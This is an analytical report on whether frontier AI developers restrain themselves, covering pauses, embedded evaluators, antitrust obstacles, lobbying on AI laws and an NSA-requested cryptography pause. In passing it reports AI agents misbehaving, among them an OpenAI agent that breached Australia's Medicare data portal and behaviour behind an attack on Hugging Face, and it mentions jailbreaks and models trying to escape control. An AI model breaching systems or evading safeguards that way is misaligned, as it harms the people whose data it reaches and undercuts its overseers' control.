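OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos within weeks. OpenAI must have been developing it well before Anthropic withheld Mythos, so GPT-5.5 was not a response to Anthropic's restraint, either to follow it or to take advantage of it.

In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training at around the same time, but for separate reasons. Anthropic disclosed its pause only afterward, so no rival could have chosen to join it. Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, which means that no third laboratory had done so by early September. Others may have paused without announcing it, but a secret pause would not get competitors to slow down.

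The November delay is a better test, because Anthropic announced it when at least a month of it remained. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day with proposals for the industry. In early December it was still too soon to know whether any competitor would postpone a training run of its own or speed up to take advantage. Outsiders might not be able to tell anyway, because companies seldom publish their training schedules, and a developer that delays a run for commercial or technical reasons can present the delay as restraint. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could at least confirm whether it keeps to its own delay.

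## Sharing information, admitting evaluators and the antitrust limit

Embedded evaluators can confirm that Anthropic is keeping to its delay only if the company shows them the right records and lets them publish their findings. Rivals that each hold back only if the others do depend on the same kind of openness. This openness burdens developers less than a pause would, but they have only partly accepted it.

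### What rivals tell each other

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share some safety information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards
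- threats, such as attempts to steal a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or hacking

Coordinated pausing would require a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities to warn its rivals. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared the information covered by their agreement. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and it gave no case of one company warning the others about a dangerous capability. Jailbreaks are easy to share because the same one often works on several companies' models and rivals gain no commercial advantage from hearing about it.

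Members have also cooperated to protect their products. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing page that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways to detect Chinese developers that copy American models by training on their outputs.

The agreement is so narrow because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear a regulator's penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum also warns governments that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing triggers a duty to report incidents. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in keeping such duties light, but its warning is probably accurate,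 and it implies that members will share less as the information becomes more damaging.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. Both results were unflattering, but the companies tested only models that were already on sale, so neither company revealed what it was building or risked having to hold back a product. The two remained rivals, and Wired reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, while still allowing access for safety tests.

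### Tests before release

Developers also let the US government test models before the public can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a year later. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the Center. xAI's agreement is the most surprising, because the company had released Grok 4 without publishing its test results.

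These agreements require less of developers than they seem to. The Center does not compete with the developers, and Congress has not given it the power to block a release. A developer may even gain by pleasing a government that is also a large customer. Rivals learn nothing from results that stay confidential, so the tests do little to support conditional restraint.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

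Outside evaluators used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, and because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

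Anthropic has begun to let evaluators in. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

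Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence is less clear than a nonprofit's.

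METR's first big study shows what evaluators can learn from such access. Over 11 weeks, its staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, but most of the study took place before the October arrangement began, so later studies may go deeper.

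METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public report in August put AI's speed-up of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version, which METR could read, added that the true figure was plausibly above two. Outsiders would not have learned of this without an evaluator inside the company. Anthropic let METR publish two weeks before the company's shares began trading, which counts in its favour, although investors may have welcomed the news that its research was accelerating.

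### What the redactions leave out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers METR's conclusions but little of the evidence. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused a week later in a letter from the head of its UK office, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The letter accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not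 prevent Anthropic from giving it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for it by 11 December. Anthropic's answer will reveal more than its first refusal, because a confidential copy would help competitors only if it leaked.

The problem would exist even if Anthropic were sincere. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know how fast Anthropic is progressing and by what methods, and much of that information would also help the rival catch up. METR's published estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, so a rival could not use it to tell whether Anthropic had cut its pace by a third.

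One solution is for the evaluator to see everything and tell rivals only whether the developer is keeping its promise. This is close to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The closest existing equivalent is METR, which is now also assessing OpenAI's models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but not of adequate staff or authority.

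Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that others can argue about it and develop standards. This objection is strongest against an auditor who pronounces a model safe. It matters less for a promise about conduct, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because an evaluator with access to the logs can check whether researchers used the model too early.

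### How far OpenAI has followed

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The agreements' terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact set categories and decides what belongs in them |
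| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
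| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's announcement promises no particular terms for this evaluator |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit given how much developers use such models in their own research. As safeguards, Transluce takes no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to the committee that oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise stresses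 Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not do.

Contact with employees is another weak point. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

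Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily but concludes, rightly it seems, that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. The episode gives some support to Amodei's "race to the top", since Altman made his promise after Anthropic made its own. But OpenAI copied the practice in a weaker form, and the agreements came two months after the promise.

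OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord's pledge on outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the programme does fulfil the pledge, Google, Meta and xAI could keep the same pledge without giving anyone employee-like access. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments might support embedded evaluators.

### Incidents and dismissals

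By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Critics and regulators can use such cases against the company, so publishing them is better evidence of openness than sharing jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell how many other cases the company has withheld.

Those affected by an incident did not always learn of it promptly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's responsibility for the delay depends partly on when it discovered the breach.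 But a plan that relies on developers to raise the alarm needs warnings to arrive within days, and this one took about three months.

OpenAI's treatment of its own staff has also raised doubts. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, according to the Associated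 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control how employees share its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. OpenAI's later rules for Apollo at least make clear which conversations the company permits, but they also let it know who is talking. Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, so a developer that discourages these conversations can weaken an evaluation considerably without refusing any formal request for access.

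### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Even if developers overcame these obstacles and could check on one another, they might be unable to agree on a pause, because agreements between rivals can violate American competition law. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, describes this problem.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The companies' motives would then be no defence.

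Even if a court applied the rule of reason instead, it might still reject safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Developers who claimed that racing makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

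Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the dangers of frontier AI are potentially catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. Even so, a cautious general counsel might advise against a pause that a court would have found lawful, because litigation could last years, successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

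The features that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge under antitrust law. A plaintiff must first show that the companies agreed. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating all help to prove the agreement and its terms. The fast detection and penalties that are needed in formal models of races would therefore add to the legal risk if developers wrote them into a contract.

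### Which versions carry the most risk

The versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe differ greatly in their exposure. The table puts the safest first.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a statute is not a conspiracy |
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | The developers have not agreed to anything |
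| Each developer contracts separately with a mutual auditor | Intermediate | Rivals promise each other nothing directly, but one company's failed test still halts the others' work |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | High | They commit themselves to restrict supply, which may be illegal per se |

Felstead does not say where in the table to put the version in which the Frontier Model Forum would make pausing a condition of membership. It probably belongs near the bottom, because the engineers lost their case over a similar kind of rule, one that an association imposed on its members.

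Apart from a law, the versions with less antitrust risk are also weaker. Irving's plan, in which one company stops for a limited time and hopes that others will follow, seems legally safer because each company could decide on its own how to respond. It would lose that advantage if the companies privately coordinated their responses. Amodei's second step, an agreement between rivals to limit the rate of progress, carries much more antitrust risk.

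### Possible cures

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, could issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They have opened a public inquiry into agreements between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect safety work by AI developers. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it could not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, and a court could disagree with it.

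Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a set capability threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear. In June he saw no sign that such a law was coming soon.

Congress could also exempt AI developers' safety agreements from antitrust law, but Felstead opposes a general exemption. If the three leading developers agreed, in the name of safety, to release no new models for a year, they could keep selling their existing models with less pressure to cut prices, and they would save much of the cost of training successors. They could also keep out newcomers by setting safety standards that smaller firms could not afford. A cartel would want much the same terms, and the danger of collusion is greater in an industry that a few companies already dominate.

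Felstead prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. These might include an independent test to trigger the pause, an outsider to decide when it ends, and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Developers would then have a lawful way to pause together, as several of their leaders say they want to do.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause, but it doesn't explain every failure to cooperate. A developer doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to give evaluators wider access, let its employees speak freely to them or tell a government promptly about a breach.

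## How developers treat regulators and legislation

Developers can influence whether a law requires them to pause. They can help such a law pass, weaken it, or fund its opponents.

In the week of 30 November 2026, leaders of four developers called for limits on AI. Amodei, Altman and Brockman published their essays. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that several of these leaders had said similar things in September, and that no new law had followed. Congress is mainly responsible for that, but a company's response to a specific rule is better evidence of what it will accept than its praise for regulation in general.

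### What each company asks for

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation by July. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, but not on how large a role the government should have. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers in more detail.

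| Company | Who could stop a model | Audits and disclosure | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test models and block releases | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random; 15 days to report stolen weights | Federal law should override state law only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | Unclear; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the tests | Audits, public safety frameworks and incident reports | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
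| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | Defers to federal authority on national security |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator that licenses models and data centres | Outside tests as part of licensing; annual transparency reports | Critical of the patchwork of existing rules |
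| Meta | Nobody before release; the government would get partly trained models and technical staff during training | No mention of outside audits | Cooperation between developers and the US government |

Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Google accepts a check before a significantly more capable model is released, but the developer would do the certifying. Only Anthropic and Microsoft clearly propose letting a public body refuse permission, and Microsoft's proposal is three years old.

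### California's first attempt

The first serious test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it, and in August they made several of the changes it wanted. They dropped a proposed new regulator and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties until a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The amended bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that none would happen. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs,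 though he was not certain.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta warned that it would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

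Anthropic made the bill more likely to pass by moving most enforcement from before a disaster to after one. Liability can still make a developer more careful, but a plan for a pause works only if someone can act before the harm occurs.

### The state laws that passed

California's next bill, SB 53, required much less. Under it, large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Before passing it, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the US government. Meta called the finished law a positive step.

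New York's RAISE Act changed more before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied the governor, Kathy Hochul, who negotiated amendments before signing the bill that December. The amendments dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Developers must still report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

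In both states, the final text kept the duties to publish and report but dropped a provision that would have given outsiders more control. In California this was an audit, and in New York it was a ban on dangerous releases. Legislators may have had their own reasons for these changes, so the changes are an imprecise measure of the companies' influence.

Audit requirements returned in July 2026, when Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). OpenAI now says that every state law should require audits. But The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI and Google disagreed with Anthropic over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months,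 apparently because Anthropic viewed it more favourably. Companies seem to have become more willing to accept audits as the idea became ordinary, while still resisting the more demanding versions.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has supported state regulation more than any other large developer has, but its lobbying in Congress has not matched its public proposals. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The company's policy framework calls for an agency that can block a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal court to block it. The court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

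*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists further weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department might never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. The bill would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. But Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security and on automated AI research.

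It is reasonable to involve a court, since Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War gave it grounds to fear that officials would abuse a power to block releases. But a law could guard against such abuse by letting the agency block a model immediately and giving the developer a right to appeal. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay on sale while the government argued its case.

After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. About six weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to let the government block releases and to leave states free to go further in most areas. Public criticism may have led the company to change its position, or the draft may have been an opening offer that it thought Congress would accept. In either case, Anthropic had privately offered lawmakers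 a weaker bill than the one it asked for in public.

### Europe's code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

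Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Google warned that European rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, though the Act still applies to Meta.

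xAI's choice fits its other conduct. It objects less to safety rules than to rules about its data, and in December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of what they train on. Meta has resisted more consistently, opposing SB 1047, the European code and any review before release.

### Money in elections

Companies and their executives also try to influence who writes the rules. The largest fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). It wants a single national framework for AI in place of differing state laws. In January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman of OpenAI, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored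 the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The same month, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the industry. Both figures date from early in the election year, so the final totals for November's midterms will be higher. Veronica Irwin of the newsletter Transformer expects spending in 2028 to be far higher still.

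At that early stage, the main fund opposing state rules had raised about six times what Anthropic gave to the other side. That ratio is a poor measure of what frontier developers want, since much of the fund's $125 million came from investors. Brockman's actions are better evidence. He signed the White House accord and co-wrote the November essay that proposed limits on superintelligence, yet he had helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a modest disclosure law. Someone who prefers national rules to state rules could consistently do all three, but only if national rules eventually arrive.

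### An order, an accord and a quieter kind of control

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. According to CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, the original draft allowed up to 90 days, and technology companies had pushed for 14. The final limit gave the companies most of the reduction they wanted. Google's head of public affairs, Kent Walker, called the order an "important step forward". The fiercest opposition came from inside the president's circle. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, phoned Trump to warn that the order would slow innovation.

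The White House accord followed in September. Its signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
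2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the companies already followed some of these practices. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

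The accord may still be harder to ignore than its wording implies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Meta is the company to watch, because Zuckerberg signed a document that calls for an outside auditor but did not mention one in his own policy essay.

Officials also appear to exercise more power than either document gives them. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, developers have already let a government stop releases though no law required them to. They may have done so because they agreed, or because the government buys their products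 and had recently shown, in its treatment of Anthropic, what it could do to a company that refused.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Only this bill would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the government's power to order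 emergency halts would start almost immediately.

The companies' policy statements suggest where each would object. Meta rejects any review before release, which puts it at odds with all three. Google's system of self-certification is incompatible with MONITOR's approvals, which resemble the licensing that Microsoft proposed in 2023. OpenAI's policy agenda leaves open whether the government's testing body should be able to halt a release, so the company would have to decide. Anthropic has publicly asked for most of what is in the SAFE AI Act, including embedded evaluators and limits on speed. If it does not campaign for that bill, or for one as strong, its requests for legislation will look much less sincere.

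### A request to stop research

The strongest test of deference so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and messages. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems whose solutions could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work.

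Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all complied, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google nearly stopped its research in November. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

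In a public statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and promptly reported them. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no pause and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A day later, Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions, because encryption was "a little bit of special case".

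If the Reuters account is correct, the companies accepted a real constraint. One of its sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The companies also seem to have complied while doubting that the policy was wise, which would make their compliance deference rather than agreement. Because the request went to three close rivals, none of them had to fear that the other two would take advantage.

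But the pause covered one narrow field, and developers continued to train and sell general-purpose models. They would have struggled to find lawful customers for a way to break the internet's encryption, which they also depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to replace it in their own systems by mid-2027. A request to stop automating AI research would threaten far more of developers' revenue, and they could not expect the NSA's secrecy to hide the effects from investors.

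Outsiders also cannot check compliance. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new but still impractical attack on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards. The models may have done that work before October, or the holding pattern may have had exceptions.

The NSA is now considering more permanent rules, which could require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. It has shown these rules to the companies, and their response will be a better test of whether they accept costly constraints than a two-month pause.

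### The case against particular rules

Companies that oppose a rule often have good reasons. A developer cannot easily tell what "reasonable care" against an unprecedented catastrophe requires, and a court might decide only after one has happened. This uncertainty is worst for a cautious company, which may hold back a harmless model. Legislators can reduce it by naming specific tests or precautions, but scientists do not yet agree on which tests to name, and a precise rule may soon be out of date.

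Conflicts between state laws are a weaker objection so far. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day limit too. Separate audits for Illinois and Massachusetts would be more wasteful, because a company might have to pay two assessors to examine the same models under different rules. This duplication is a good argument for passing a strong national law, but not for cancelling state laws before Congress has done so.

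The most serious objection to rules that slow research is that they would not bind developers in China. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicts that the NSA's restrictions will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The objection is much weaker against audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which need not slow a company by more than a few days.

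Critics of the largest developers make the opposite complaint, that these companies want rules because the rules will hurt other companies. Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic could pay for it with less than three hours' revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a company with annual revenue of $40 million would have to spend half its revenue.

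The accusation fits existing laws badly, however, because California and New York exempt companies with revenue below $500 million. For a company at that threshold, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue. The accusation also fits rules on speed less well than rules on paperwork. Amodei's proposed waiting period would most burden the companies with the best models, though it would also help a leader by stopping others from overtaking it quickly. Sacks has a stronger case about the many small, customized models that businesses use, which a law for frontier developers should not cover unless the models themselves are dangerous.

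### Rules that developers accept

Most frontier developers now accept rules that require them to publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an auditor. They prefer an auditor who checks whether they followed their own procedures. They more strongly resist rules that would let someone else set the standard, let a regulator act before any harm occurs, or delay a release. Anthropic accepts the most rules, at least in public, and Meta accepts the fewest.

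Cost explains part of this pattern, but control also seems to matter. An annual audit probably costs a developer more than an unused government power to block releases, yet companies have fought harder against the power. They have complied more readily when an agency made a specific, confidential request of several rivals at once, perhaps because such a request sets no precedent that a later administration or a private plaintiff could use against them. Legislators who want to make pacing compulsory should therefore expect less help from developers than the November essays promised.

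## Self-restraint in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear operators, biologists and makers of synthetic DNA have all tried to restrain themselves, and some of these efforts are decades old. The results depended largely on who bore the burden of the restraint, who could detect cheating, what cheaters stood to lose, and whether a government backed the scheme.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

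The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to set up procedures, for example to reduce waste, but each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

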